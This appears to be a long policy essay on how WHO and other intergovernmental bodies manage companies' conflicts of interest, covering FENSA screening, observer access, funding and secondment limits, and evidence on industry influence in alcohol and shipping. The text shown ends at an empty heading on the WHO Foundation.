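# Conflict-of-interest rules for private companies in intergovernmental bodies, and what an AI safety rule-setter could adopt

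## What a conflict of interest is and how companies reach intergovernmental bodies

An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose members are states, and many write rules or guidance for an industry. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments on medicines and diet, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) regulates shipping, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission develops international food standards. Companies in those industries can gain or lose money from the result, and they also employ many of the people who understand the subject best. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore set out which outside organisations a body may work with, what those organisations may pay for or attend, and what the body's experts and staff must declare about their own ties to industry. A body that set safety rules for artificial intelligence would face the same problem acutely, because the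 developers hold much of the expertise and the evidence.

Most of these bodies have the same basic structure. Member states make the decisions, each through a delegation its government appoints. At WHO, they meet in the World Health Assembly, and a smaller Executive Board meets between sessions. A secretariat, the body's permanent staff, prepares the papers and carries out what the states decide. Committees of outside experts give scientific advice or draft technical text. Observers attend meetings without a vote and may speak if the chair agrees. The decisions vary widely in how binding they are. IMO can adopt regulations by majority, and states can then enforce them even against the ships of countries that opposed them, according to Prehn's (2025) dissertation on IMO decision-making.

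The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), or FENSA, governs how WHO deals with companies, nongovernmental organisations, philanthropic foundations and universities, which it calls "non-State actors". FENSA divides norm-setting into four stages: gathering information, preparing, drafting the text and deciding on it. A company with no vote can still shape a rule during the first three stages.

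### Why bodies let companies in, and what they risk

In *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017), the legal scholar Berman attributes industry's growing role to a lack of expertise among the officials who write standards, who struggle to keep up with complex, fast-changing products. Companies can also tell drafters which requirements a factory could meet and what they would cost. Rules do little unless companies follow them, and the World Health Assembly listed the chance to improve outside organisations' compliance with WHO's norms as a benefit of engagement, along with extra resources.

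The argument for limits starts from the same gap. Berman distinguishes two ways an industry can capture a regulator, or bend its rules toward the industry's interests. In "information capture", the regulator depends on industry for its facts, and the selection of those facts tilts the standard. In "representational capture", the regulator hears mostly from one side. Both can happen without bribery and are usually legal.

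Other companies can also lose out. Berman's example is the International Conference on Harmonization, a network of drug regulators and makers of patented medicines from the United States, the European Union and Japan. It wrote demanding standards for approving new drugs. Regulators then applied them to generic copies, which experts consider scientifically unjustified. The cost fell on generic manufacturers, who were not originally part of the network.

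A regulator that knows little about a technology most needs the industry's information and is least able to notice bias in it. The danger therefore depends largely on whether anyone else can check what the companies supply. Under FENSA, WHO treats outside inputs as evidence only after analysing them independently.

### Five routes into the room

Companies reach intergovernmental bodies most directly through national delegations, because governments can generally appoint whom they like. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found that Brazil's delegation to a July 2017 meeting of IMO's environment committee included five advisers from Vale, a multinational with large shipping interests. It also found that eight of the Marshall Islands' twelve representatives worked for the private company that runs the country's ship registry under contract (Bunker Index, 2018). Many IMO members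 let representatives of shipowners, shipbuilders or commodity companies speak for them in working groups, according to Climate Home News.

Observer seats are the second route. Only states can be members of Codex, but nongovernmental organisations may observe, and Berman points out that Codex does not distinguish between those that represent businesses and those that represent the public. Industry groups far outnumber consumer groups among the observers.

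Companies can also reach intergovernmental bodies less visibly through expert committees, where advisers sit as individuals and the company's name may not appear anywhere. During the swine flu pandemic, critics accused WHO of relying on scientists who were drafting guidance and had received funding from drug companies that stood to gain from it. They also accused WHO of not publishing the conflict.

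Donors can influence an intergovernmental body indirectly by choosing which projects to fund, which gives them some say over what the body works on, whatever it then concludes. Rodwin (2020), in *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest*, recounts how member states froze their regular dues or failed to pay them in the 1980s. WHO turned to voluntary contributions for projects that donor governments chose, and later to the Gates Foundation. Rodwin, a law professor, argues that this reduced WHO's discretion and shifted its priorities. By 2010, WHO's leaders were also advocating funding from for-profit corporations.

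The last route is secondment, in which one organisation lends an employee to another. Suppose a chemical company lends a toxicologist to a secretariat for two years. The toxicologist drafts the background paper on a solvent that the company sells, then returns to the company. WHO accepts no secondments from companies.

Companies can reach the same meeting by several routes. *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026), by the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out, draws on the provisional participant list of the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026. The coalition found 103 companies and industry associations with records of lobbying against climate policy. Of their delegates, 222 held "Party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams (Anderson, 2026, *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*). Another 203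 came in through nongovernmental organisations, 45 were guests of the host country, Türkiye, and 31 sat on countries' official negotiating delegations. The coalition wants these groups excluded and counted only those with poor lobbying scores, so the figures do not describe business delegates in general.

Counting the company representatives in delegations measures industry's access, which is easier to establish than its influence. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks 'Captured' by Industry* covered a study by the think tank InfluenceMap, which found that 31 of 100 member states at an IMO environment meeting had brought business representatives. One of the study's authors concluded that industry had "completely captured" IMO's policymaking bodies, which seems too strong. *Navigating Norms and Invisible Rules*, a case study based on interviews and observation of the negotiations, found that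 shared beliefs about how IMO ought to deliberate help business in some ways and constrain it in others, and sometimes override the industry's economic weight. E-International Relations also notes, as evidence against capture, that IMO has adopted stringent limits on sulphur. A delegation full of company employees is still good reason for a safeguard, even though it does not establish who wrote the rule.

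### What counts as a conflict of interest

In FENSA, WHO defines a conflict of interest as a situation where a secondary interest could unduly influence the independence or objectivity of someone's professional judgement about a primary interest, or where people could reasonably perceive such an influence. The primary interest is WHO's work, and the secondary interest is "a vested interest in the outcome of WHO's work in a given area", which need not be financial. The World Health Assembly added that a conflict means there is a risk of improper conduct, not that any has occurred.

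An adviser who helps write vaccine guidance and owns shares in a vaccine maker has a conflict of interest. The primary interest is sound guidance, and the secondary interest is the shares. The conflict exists from the first meeting, even if the advice is faultless.

Conflict-of-interest rules look at a person's situation, even though people with conflicts of interest often protest that money would never sway them. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, by a National Academies committee on conflicts in American medicine, explains why. Outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. They can't simply judge the decision on its merits either, because many of the people it affects lack the knowledge, and those who have it may find the error only after the damage is done. People can also be influenced without noticing.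 The rules concentrate on financial ties because money is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because the committee thought it more corrupting.

The committee also treated conflicts as a matter of degree. Undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value, as the relationship becomes longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion. The possible harm grows with the reach of the decision and shrinks if someone independent reviews it. Advice on an international standard will often have wide reach, since national regulators may copy the standard into their own rules.

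Many policies sort conflicts into types. The OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has guidelines for public officials that separate three:

- In an *actual* conflict, an official has private interests that could improperly influence the official's present duties. The adviser with the vaccine shares is an example.
- In an *apparent* conflict, it looks that way but is not so. The adviser sold the shares last year and an old register still lists them.
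- In a *potential* conflict, the trouble would begin only if the duties changed, say if an adviser on road safety who owned vaccine shares moved to the vaccine committee.

More recent training slides from OECD (2026) use "perceived" for the second type. If a private interest has actually corrupted a decision, the 2003 guidelines classify the case as misconduct or abuse of office, which calls for a different procedure.

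The National Academies committee disliked the distinction between actual and perceived conflicts because it suggests that a conflict becomes real only when someone gives in to it, and because it lets uninformed suspicion count as a charge. WHO's definition largely avoids both problems by including perceived conflicts but requiring that the perception be reasonable. The general standards of conduct for UN staff, by contrast, dropped perception from their definition, according to Sukayri (2017) in *Review of Mechanisms and Policies Addressing Conflict of Interest*, written for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit. The 2002 version had covered staff who would "appear" to benefit improperly.

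All these examples concern individuals. A conflict can also be institutional, meaning that an outside organisation's interest could unduly influence WHO's own work, perhaps because WHO relies on that organisation's money. The World Health Assembly judged that the risk could be highest where commercial interests conflict with WHO's policies and its impartiality in setting norms. UN bodies have paid far less attention to institutional conflicts than to personal ones. Sukayri found that personal conflicts were well covered on paper across the UN system, but called organisational conflicts "an unexplored territory".

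Wagner-Rizvi argues that WHO's engagement framework, FENSA, confuses a conflict *of* interest with conflicting interests. A soft-drink company and a health agency have conflicting interests because they want different things. On Rodwin's account of the legal meaning, a conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty of loyalty or independent judgement has a tie that compromises it. Only the agency has such a duty, so on this account only the agency can have a conflict of interest.

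The disagreement matters in practice because a loosely defined concept is easy to stretch. *The World Health Organization, Corporate Power, and the Prevention and Management* recounts that when WHO drafted guidance on conflicts of interest in nutrition policy, commercial groups argued both that the term should cover only individuals and that it should include "philosophical" and "political" bias. If every opinion counted as a conflict, everyone would have one, and owning shares in an affected company would seem unremarkable.

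### Disclose, manage, recuse, exclude

A body that finds a conflict can respond in four ways, listed from weakest to strongest. It can require disclosure, so the vaccine adviser declares the shares. It can manage the conflict by having the adviser sell the shares or place them in a blind trust, or by having the secretariat restrict which papers the adviser sees. It can require recusal, so the adviser leaves the discussion and the decision on vaccines but stays for everything else. Or it can exclude the adviser from the committee. The same four responses apply to organisations. A body can publish an organisation's funding, attach conditions to its donations, keep it out of the drafting of norms, or refuse to deal with it at all, as WHO does with the tobacco and arms industries.

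Disclosure is the easiest step, and bodies rely on it too much. The OECD guidelines stress that declaring an interest does not in itself resolve the conflict; someone has to read the declaration and act on it. Recusal suits an occasional conflict, but if the conflict comes up at every meeting, the guidelines favour giving the person other duties.

Excluding people with conflicts of interest also excludes their knowledge, and rules that are too strict may be unworkable or keep good people away. The National Academies committee accepted that a hospital might let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design its first trial if safety depends on that scientist's involvement. Rodwin would allow few such exceptions for organisations. In Rodwin's view, governments following WHO's draft nutrition guidance would only weigh benefits against risks, so a conflict alone would never rule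 out a partner. Rodwin would instead have governments presume against partners with significant conflicts and look for another way to reach the same goal.

A rule usually covers one route, however strong it is. A ban on delegates who came through nongovernmental organisations would have stopped 203 of the people Kick Big Polluters Out counted at the Antalya summit, but not the other 298, who came at a government's invitation. Similarly, an expert's declaration does not disclose a company's gift to the body's secretariat. Disclosure by government delegates at the summit was also incomplete. Gulati (2026) reported in *COP31* that Transparency International found 19 per cent of all national delegates did not reveal their relationship to whoever had nominated them.

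Closing one route can also make the remaining ones more valuable. The WHO tobacco treaty keeps the industry out of policymaking. Reuters' *Documents reveal Philip Morris' campaign to subvert the world's anti-smoking treaty* drew on internal papers in which Philip Morris aimed to get more delegates from outside health agencies into national delegations. The number of delegates from ministries with an interest in tax, finance or agriculture rose from a few dozen in 2006 to more than 100. Governments may have had their own reasons for sending them, and the figures do not show how much of the rise, if any, was due to the company. These delegates were public officials, so a rule covering only company employees would have missed them. A secretariat can do little about this route because it works for the governments that choose the delegates, so any limit has to come from the member states.

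## How WHO screens organisations before it works with them

Until 2016, WHO had separate rules for nongovernmental organisations and companies. The World Health Assembly had adopted the principles for relations with nongovernmental organisations, but the Executive Board had only "noted" the guidelines for dealing with companies, so those guidelines had less authority. On 28 May 2016 the Assembly replaced both documents with FENSA, which combines a common framework with a separate policy for each of the four kinds of non-State actor.

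Governments took more than two years to agree on WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. They held an informal consultation in October 2013 and were still divided in May 2016. The draft that WHO sent to that month's Assembly had provisionally agreed passages in green, passages without consensus in yellow, and passages not yet discussed in no colour. *Towards Preventing and Managing Conflict of Interest in Nutrition Policy* describes the negotiation as the "most protracted and fractious" part of WHO's latest reforms.

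The subject was already sensitive because WHO's leaders wanted more outside funding and several controversies had raised suspicions of undue influence, including one over WHO's part in an international taskforce against counterfeit medicines. Some health groups feared that rules meant to limit companies' influence would instead give companies a recognised place at WHO. In January 2016, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, told the Executive Board that the draft was a "Trojan horse" that would legitimise private influence on WHO's decisions.

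### From first contact to decision

WHO checks the organisation and the project separately. Due diligence covers who runs the organisation, who funds it and what it does. Risk assessment covers the work it would do with WHO. A vaccine maker, for example, might be allowed to speak at a workshop on cold storage but not to work on a guideline about who should get its vaccine.

The process usually starts in a WHO technical unit, a department that handles a subject such as tuberculosis or nutrition. After exploratory talks with an outside organisation, the unit considers whether working together would serve WHO's interests and fit its principles and current priorities. If so, the unit looks the organisation up in WHO's register and asks for any missing information.

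FENSA requires the organisation to disclose its legal status, aims, membership, governance, assets, annual income, funding sources and main affiliations. According to WHO's July 2023 staff manual, the unit collects the founding document, the membership of the governing body, lists of donors and sponsors, and the names of any parent organisation or subsidiaries. An authorised representative must also sign and date a statement about ties to the tobacco and arms industries. The unit then writes a concept note on the project that sets out each side's role, the budget and the expected results.

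All of this goes to a FENSA focal point, the person designated to screen proposals for that division or regional office. The focal point can deal with a proposal under a short procedure or refer it to WHO's specialist Due Diligence and Non-State Actors Unit. The manual's examples of high-risk proposals are those that raise a conflict of interest, involve norms and standards, or bring together several parties with different roles. Under the manual, the focal point "may" refer even these proposals to the unit, but does not have to.

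During due diligence, staff compare the organisation's account of itself with other sources, such as press coverage, company analysts' reports and government records. They try to find out what the organisation wants from WHO and expects in return. They also look at its financial stability and its record on health, labour, the environment and business ethics. Under the manual, they also check the organisation and the members of its governing bodies against the UN Security Council's sanctions list. Finally, staff place the organisation in one of the four groups, which determines the specific policy that applies to it.

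To assess risk, staff consider how likely a problem is and how much damage it could do. Conflict of interest is one of several risks FENSA lists. A partner might also improperly influence WHO's standards or damage WHO's reputation. It might use the project mainly for its own purposes, present it as an endorsement of a product, or use it to improve a bad image or gain an advantage over competitors. The framework does not weight these risks, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same proposal.

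The specialists or the focal point then make a recommendation. WHO can accept the project, accept it with measures to reduce the risk, or refuse it. It can also continue or end an existing partnership. The benefits to public health and to WHO's mandate must outweigh the time, the expense and the risks that remain after any such measures. A conflict of interest therefore counts against a project but does not necessarily rule it out. Rodwin criticised this approach in WHO's nutrition guidance.

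The manager of the technical unit that proposed the project makes the final decision. This is the widest discretion in the procedure, and the manager's own programme stands to gain from approval. The main check is the FENSA Proposal Review Committee, which advises on cases that involve significant risk, require a consistent interpretation of the rules, or have caused disagreement between the proposing unit and the assessors. In these cases, the committee makes a recommendation and the Director-General, WHO's head, decides. An objection from the assessors can therefore move the decision from the manager to the Director-General, but only if someone refers the case to the committee.

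After WHO agrees to work with an organisation, it publishes an entry in an online register that summarises the information the organisation supplied and describes in general terms what they do together. The organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its entry and must update it every year. WHO marks lapsed entries as archived and can consult them if the organisation applies again.

Member States can see more than the public can. They can read summaries of the due diligence, the risk assessment and the steps WHO took to manage the risks, and they can request the full report through a secure platform. Some confidential material is restricted to a few WHO staff. The public can therefore learn that WHO works with a company, but usually not why WHO considered it safe to do so. WHO need not list refusals in the public register, because it only has to publish once it decides to engage.

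### When a charity counts as a company

A company could avoid the stricter rules for business by working through a charity or research institute that it pays for. Paragraph 13 of FENSA therefore requires WHO to treat a non-profit as a private sector entity, whatever its legal form, if due diligence shows that companies influence it strongly enough. They can do so through funding, by taking part in its decisions, or in some other way.

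Suppose an invented charity, the Hydration Institute, gets 70% of its income from one soft-drink maker, and two of its nine board members work for that company. The institute offers WHO a survey of what schoolchildren drink, which WHO could use in a guideline on sugary drinks.

The donor list shows that 70% of the institute's budget comes from one company, but FENSA sets no percentage at which a charity counts as a private sector entity. WHO has to judge how much influence the money gives the company, and two parts of the framework support different answers. The definition of a private sector entity includes bodies that are not "at arm's length" from their commercial sponsors. To be at arm's length, the institute must be independent, take no instructions, and either clearly not be under the company's influence or clearly not reasonably be seen as under it. The institute would find this hard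 to show, because it would lose more than two-thirds of its budget if the company left. However, paragraph 13 allows WHO to keep the institute in the nongovernmental group if its decision-making remains free of undue influence. The institute could point to the seven other board members and perhaps to a written rule that donors have no say in its research.

If WHO classifies the institute as a private sector entity, all the company rules apply, including the ban on paying for WHO's normative work. If WHO keeps it classified as a nongovernmental organisation, WHO "may" still apply some of those rules, and could choose to include the ban. The stricter classification seems right because the main donor sells the product that the guideline would cover, but another assessor could justify the milder one under the same rules.

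The survey needs a risk assessment under either classification. WHO could refuse the survey, or it could accept it as one source among several, publish the data and have its own analysts check the sampling and the questions. The institute would pose less risk if it only wanted to attend a briefing on clean water in schools.

The drink maker could also hide its influence by sending some of its money through a trade association and a family foundation. The list might then show three modest donors instead of one dominant one. Someone would have to trace the money back to the company, and an assessor with many proposals to review may not have time.

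### Exclusions, shortcuts and penalties

Paragraph 44 bans WHO from working with the tobacco and arms industries. The manager cannot make an exception, however large the benefit to public health. The tobacco ban is broader than the arms ban because it also covers non-State actors that work to further the industry's interests. WHO's manual calls for a case-by-case assessment of organisations that take money from the arms industry or deal with arms companies.

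Even this rule requires judgement in borderline cases. In WHO's third annual report on FENSA, *Engagement with non-State actors* (2018), the Director-General told the Executive Board that staff had struggled to define "furthering the interests" of the tobacco industry consistently. An association of shopkeepers that campaigns against cigarette taxes probably fits the phrase, but a university whose endowment includes a few tobacco shares is a harder case.

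Under paragraph 45, WHO is to exercise "particular caution" with other organisations whose policies or activities damage health and conflict with its norms, especially those on noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes. Makers of alcohol and unhealthy food are obvious candidates. But the paragraph adds no separate test or higher level of approval. WHO's manual prescribes a case-by-case assessment for these organisations, "as for other proposed engagements", so the extra caution depends on the assessors.

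Low-risk proposals can follow a simplified procedure under paragraph 28. A proposal may be low-risk because it repeats one that WHO has already assessed, or because it does not involve policies, norms or standards. FENSA makes the full procedure the rule for all other proposals. The 2023 manual nearly reverses this by having focal points carry out the simplified procedure and saying they may refer proposals they consider high-risk. WHO had already widened the simplified procedure by late 2018, after staff tried out a first version of the guide. WHO says it regularly enters into thousands of engagements, so it needs some kind of shortcut. But if a focal point misjudges a proposal at the start, the specialists may never see it.

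Some dealings fall outside FENSA. WHO has other rules for buying goods and services, for assessing individual products, and for experts who advise it in a personal capacity. Codex, the food standards body, has its own rules, so FENSA does not cover the industry groups among its observers.

Paragraph 73 of FENSA lets the Director-General apply the procedures flexibly in an emergency. During an outbreak, for example, WHO may need a logistics company's help within days, and a full check could take too long. The Director-General must inform Member States "without undue delay" and justify the flexibility in the next annual report. These safeguards apply largely after the event, and FENSA sets no fixed limit on how long the flexibility can last.

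The penalties in paragraphs 69 to 71 range from a reminder to ending the partnership, with a warning and a cease-and-desist letter in between. Breaches include supplying wrong information, delaying it significantly, using WHO's name in marketing and attempting to exert undue influence. WHO must return any contribution that it later finds broke the rules. It cannot fine a company, and a breach in one project does not automatically end an organisation's other projects unless it was important and intentional. These penalties matter most to a partner that values its association with WHO, and a company that wanted only to get its evidence into one consultation would have little to lose afterwards.

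### How the screening has worked

The Assembly gave WHO two years to put FENSA fully into operation. By May 2018, the register was running and WHO had completed several of the other tools, but senior managers had postponed the organisation-wide launch of the electronic system for moving proposals from one step to the next because staff needed more training and support than expected. In the 2018 report, WHO also acknowledged that it had trouble deciding how far outside organisations could contribute to normative work, since it needed some of their data but did not want their influence.

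The Assembly had also asked for an evaluation in 2019. WHO advertised for an outside contractor that May in *Initial evaluation of the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors* (2019). According to WHO's *Thematic evaluations*, the evaluation was meant to assess how far WHO had implemented FENSA and how the framework had affected its work, and to recommend improvements. The evaluators did not assess the framework itself, so their findings do not show whether its rules were strict enough.

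*Engagement with NSAs*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health activists, quotes the evaluation's main results. The evaluators praised FENSA as more coherent than the separate policies it replaced and as a precedent for the rest of the UN. But they found that WHO was implementing it in an "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic manner". Staff felt that senior management had not supported it at first. WHO had no organisation-wide strategy and too little money, and many employees were tired of reforms. Some described WHO as "increasingly paralysed" by its own rules.

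The evaluators also found that WHO's reporting focused mainly on activities and outputs rather than effects. WHO could describe its partnerships and training without knowing whether screening had prevented any undue influence. The evaluators' six recommendations included a systematic way to monitor and track engagement, better access to specialist advice, better staff understanding of risks and benefits, and an overall strategy for engagement.

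WHO responded in part by reactivating the network of focal points and the Proposal Review Committee. Both had existed in 2018, which suggests that they had since fallen out of use. By 2023, according to the staff manual, the committee was meeting regularly.

A more direct test comes from WHO's work on alcohol, where "particular caution" ought to apply. Leung and Casswell (2021), in *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO’s Consultative Processes*, compared WHO's consultations on a global alcohol action plan with what FENSA requires. They used public documents and sorted the submissions to two online consultations by type of organisation:

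| Source of submission | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with known links to the alcohol industry | 43 | 63 |
| Civil society, including universities | 113 | 143 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 33 | 22 |
| Unknown affiliation | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 189 | 251 |

Most of the 63 industry submissions in 2020 came from trade associations, but seven came from industry-funded nonprofits. Of the 23 organisations with unknown affiliations, 21 were think tanks in the Atlas Network, which promotes free markets. WHO asked respondents about commercial interests in alcohol in both 2019 and 2020 but published only the 2019 answers, so Leung and Casswell had to search the organisations' websites, few of which fully disclosed their funding. They also found that organisations with known links to the tobacco industry took part in both consultations, despite the ban. WHO published no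 minutes of an online meeting with alcohol companies in June 2021.

Leung and Casswell concluded that WHO's due diligence and risk assessment "appeared to be inadequate". They were right to be cautious, because they could not see internal files and WHO may have carried out checks that it did not publish. The tobacco-linked submissions are harder to explain, because FENSA expressly covers electronic consultations and a tobacco link is the one thing that should lead to exclusion without any weighing of benefits. Screening is probably weakest for open web forms, since anyone can submit a comment before WHO has checked who they are.

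Member States have sometimes compensated for weak screening, and in the case of alcohol their pressure produced a firmer limit than paragraph 45 had. In 2018 the secretariat proposed holding dialogues with several industries, including alcohol, every six months. After twelve states objected, WHO cut its meetings with alcohol companies to one a year. WHO then told staff in a 2019 internal document to limit contact to "dialogue" and avoid anything that looked like a partnership.

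More recent complaints concern what WHO discloses. IBFAN (2025), the International Baby Food Action Network, which campaigns against the marketing of breast-milk substitutes, told the Executive Board that WHO's latest annual report listed many collaborations without making clear who the partners were or what they were responsible for. It also found no mention of conflict-of-interest safeguards. NCD Alliance (2026), a network of organisations working on noncommunicable diseases, welcomed WHO's progress with FENSA but was concerned about "the growing number of engagement proposals involving private sector entities". It linked this concern to WHO's financial difficulties and asked Member States to have WHO name the companies in its reports.

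The growth described in the Alliance's briefing could mean that companies are applying more often and WHO is turning more of them away, or that WHO is looking for money and approving more. The briefing does not count proposals or refusals. Telling which explanation is right would require both the number of proposals and the number that WHO refused or accepted only on conditions. Not all organisations that have gone through the process find it inadequate. Médecins Sans Frontières' *Report on the implementation of the framework of engagement with non-state actors*, a statement on the 2026 annual report, supports WHO's cooperation with outside groups. The medical charity has itself supplied the documents for due diligence, but it has no product to sell and is not the kind of applicant that worries the critics.

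### The dispute over corporate access

Some critics object to FENSA's purpose, so better implementation would not satisfy them. IBFAN argues in Baby Milk Action's *Evaluation of WHO’s Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA)* that the framework threatens WHO's role in setting health norms and will lead to "misplaced trust" and "image transfer", where a company benefits from WHO's reputation. Rodwin objects to the term "non-State actor" because it treats businesses and public-interest groups as equals and so legitimises companies' part in developing policy. In 2017, worried civil society groups asked the Geneva Global Health Hub (G2H2) to host a working group called "FENSA Watch", which planned to examine the register and WHO's handbooks for staff and outside organisations.

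WHO argued in the 2018 report that it could not reach its main goals for 2019 to 2023 without stronger and more systematic engagement with outside organisations. Health Policy Watch's *WHO aims to broaden dialogue with civil society* quotes Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus telling the Executive Board that "FENSA is not a fence". Tedros defended a collaboration with Google on an app that promotes physical activity, and acknowledged that many people had been afraid of "giving out our brand". Millions of people who would never read a WHO guideline might use an app, and WHO has no comparable way to reach them.

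Companies argue that they can help carry out health policy. In 2012 the large alcohol producers welcomed what they called their "important positive role" in WHO's alcohol strategy and promised action on marketing codes, under-age drinking and drink driving. Public health advocates replied that the companies had misrepresented that role. WHO's Director-General at the time agreed that the industry had no part in formulating policy.

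Companies were already meeting WHO under weaker guidelines long before FENSA was adopted in 2016, but critics are right that FENSA gave their access a standard procedure and a more respectable status. How much this matters depends on the work. Working with companies on a fitness app mainly puts WHO's reputation at risk, whereas alcohol companies that help with a plan to reduce drinking would lose sales if the plan succeeded. A good procedure for weighing their help against the risk does not remove that conflict.

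NCD Alliance's *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* asks WHO to bring the alcohol, unhealthy food and drink, breast-milk substitute and fossil fuel industries under paragraph 44, alongside tobacco and arms. This would take the decision to engage away from managers who may need a partner's money or expertise. In 2005, WHO's Director-General rejected the comparison between alcohol and tobacco, saying that "engagement was necessary" with the alcohol industry.

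Such a ban would also be harder to write than the tobacco ban, because many food companies sell both healthy and unhealthy products and WHO would have to decide which companies to include. The Alliance asks WHO to stop engaging with these industries in health policymaking, whereas paragraph 44 bars any engagement with the tobacco industry. A ban limited to policymaking would be easier to defend, because WHO could still talk to a food manufacturer about removing salt from its products while excluding it from work on the salt guideline.

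## What admitted companies may fund, staff and attend

A company that passes WHO's screening still faces limits on the meetings it can join, the work it can pay for and the staff it can lend. The limits are tightest for normative work, which means setting policies, norms and standards. For example, a company that makes asthma inhalers might want to influence WHO's guideline on treating asthma.

### Meetings

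WHO could invite the inhaler maker to a hearing, where the company would present its trial results and answer questions but could not join a debate. Under FENSA, WHO should invite all interested organisations to a hearing on the same basis and document who took part and what they argued. WHO could also invite the company to a consultation, which is a freer exchange of information and views, in person or online. WHO can draw on both hearings and consultations when it writes a guideline. FENSA classes briefings, scientific conferences and similar events as "other meetings", which play no part in setting norms.

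A company can attend these other meetings only for an item in which it has a particular interest and to which it can contribute. It may exchange information and views there, but the World Health Assembly added the words "never for the formulation of advice". Another rule bars companies from all decision-making at WHO. The inhaler maker can therefore tell WHO what its trials found, but its employees cannot help decide what the guideline recommends.

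Keeping a company's scientist out of a drafting session is easier than stopping them from giving advice. For example, a scientist who tells a hearing that many patients did badly on a low dose is supplying information but also arguing for a higher dose. Publishing such claims is the main check, because it lets others challenge them, but WHO has to publish companies' contributions only "wherever possible".

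The ban on formulating advice applies equally to nongovernmental organisations, foundations and universities, so a patients' group has no more say over the wording than the inhaler maker. The rules on hosting meetings are stricter for companies. WHO can organise or cosponsor a meeting with a charity, but it does not cosponsor meetings that companies organise or that a health-related company also cosponsors.

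### Official relations

Some organisations can also attend the World Health Assembly and the Executive Board, under a status called "official relations". The Board can grant it to nongovernmental organisations, philanthropic foundations and international business associations. An individual company cannot hold it, so the inhaler maker would have to go through its trade association.

The association would normally need at least two years of systematic work with WHO, and attending each other's meetings does not count by itself. It would also have to agree with WHO on a three-year collaboration plan, free from primarily commercial concerns, which WHO would publish in its register. A Board committee examines each application before the Board decides, and a rejected organisation must usually wait two years to reapply.

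An organisation in official relations with WHO may send a representative without a vote, submit a statement for WHO to post online before the debate, and speak if the chair invites it or agrees to its request. It follows the same rules as everyone else in all other dealings with WHO. The Board reviews each organisation every three years. It can end the relationship if the organisation neglects the plan, stops updating its register entry or no longer meets the criteria, or if the Board no longer considers the relationship appropriate.

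Paragraph 56 of FENSA also requires non-State actors at these meetings to declare their delegates' affiliations, including any position a delegate holds in an affiliated organisation. If a manager from the inhaler company attended for the trade association, the association would have to declare both roles. Paragraph 56 does not apply this duty to governments, so if a health ministry appointed the same manager to its national delegation, the paragraph would not require anyone to declare the manager's company job.

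### Money

Paragraphs 13 and 14 of the private-sector policy set out what companies may fund. No company may pay for normative work, even if its business has nothing to do with the subject. Whether a company may pay for other work depends on what it stands to gain.

If WHO ran a project to supply inhalers to rural clinics, it could accept money from a bank, because the bank's business is unrelated to WHO's. It could not accept money from the inhaler maker, which has a direct commercial interest in the outcome. A company that makes other lung drugs might have only an indirect interest, so WHO should be cautious and either invite other companies with a similar interest to contribute too or explain why it could not. WHO should also take more care when one donor provides a larger share of the money.

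Paragraph 14 also forbids company funding so large that a programme could not survive without it. This limit applies to the private sector as a whole, so ten companies giving modest amounts could breach it together. FENSA's explicit warning against relying on "one single source of funding" appears in its policy on philanthropic foundations and is weaker, since it says only that WHO's programmes "should strive" to avoid such dependence. The foundations policy also contains no general ban on paying for normative work. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* reports on a study of the US$5.5 billion that the Gates Foundation donated to WHO between 2000 and 2024. More than half went to polio and vaccine-related projects, and the study suggested that such earmarked donations were skewing WHO's priorities. A foundation with no product to sell can therefore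 influence WHO's agenda in ways that FENSA does not allow companies to try.

Clinical trials and product development are exceptions to the rule on direct commercial interests. WHO may let a company help pay for a trial of the company's own product if the research matters for public health, WHO requested it, and without WHO's involvement it would not happen or would not meet international standards. WHO must control how the trial runs and what it publishes. For joint product development, the company should normally agree to make the product widely available, with a preferential price for the public sector in developing countries. WHO accepts a conflict of interest in these cases because it gets something specific in return, and the contract makes the exchange enforceable.

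The policy also lets a company contribute to the overall cost of a WHO meeting, but the company cannot pay for the reception or for chosen guests to travel there. WHO must acknowledge company donations publicly and list them in its accounts. The donor gets no privilege in return and cannot use the gift in advertising.

Earmarking weakens all these limits because money is interchangeable. If a company pays for nurse training that WHO would have funded anyway, WHO can spend the money it saves on a guideline. The ban on funding normative work is still useful because the company cannot choose which guideline WHO writes or threaten to withdraw money from one it dislikes.

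### Staff

FENSA lists no exceptions to the ban on secondments from companies. Governments could not agree whether other non-State actors should be allowed to lend staff, so the Assembly asked the secretariat to draw up criteria. According to WHO's staff manual, these secondments can last two years at most. Secondees cannot manage or supervise others, approve WHO's norms and standards, or act as a link to their employer. Each must complete a declaration of interest, which WHO's ethics unit must clear. WHO also checks the employer and publishes the secondment, with a justification, in its annual report.

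The employer pays all the costs and proposes the candidates, at least three if possible. WHO chooses among them without an open competition. A well-funded university or foundation can therefore offer WHO expertise that WHO could not otherwise afford, in a subject that interests the donor.

Gopakumar (2017) argued in *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, that the secretariat had weakened the Assembly's instructions. The Assembly had wanted to keep secondees out of "managerial and/or sensitive positions". The secretariat replaced "sensitive" with positions that involve validating or approving norms, so a secondee could still draft a norm if someone else approved it. This gap is serious because the first draft often determines what later discussion is about. The manual still has the narrower wording.

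Gopakumar also described a way round the ban on company staff. An employee could leave a company, join a charity or university and then go to WHO on secondment, because the criteria set no waiting period. The manual requires only that the person work for the lending organisation before the secondment begins. The declaration of interest might expose the earlier job, but the ethics unit would then have to decide whether it mattered.

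### The WHO Foundation

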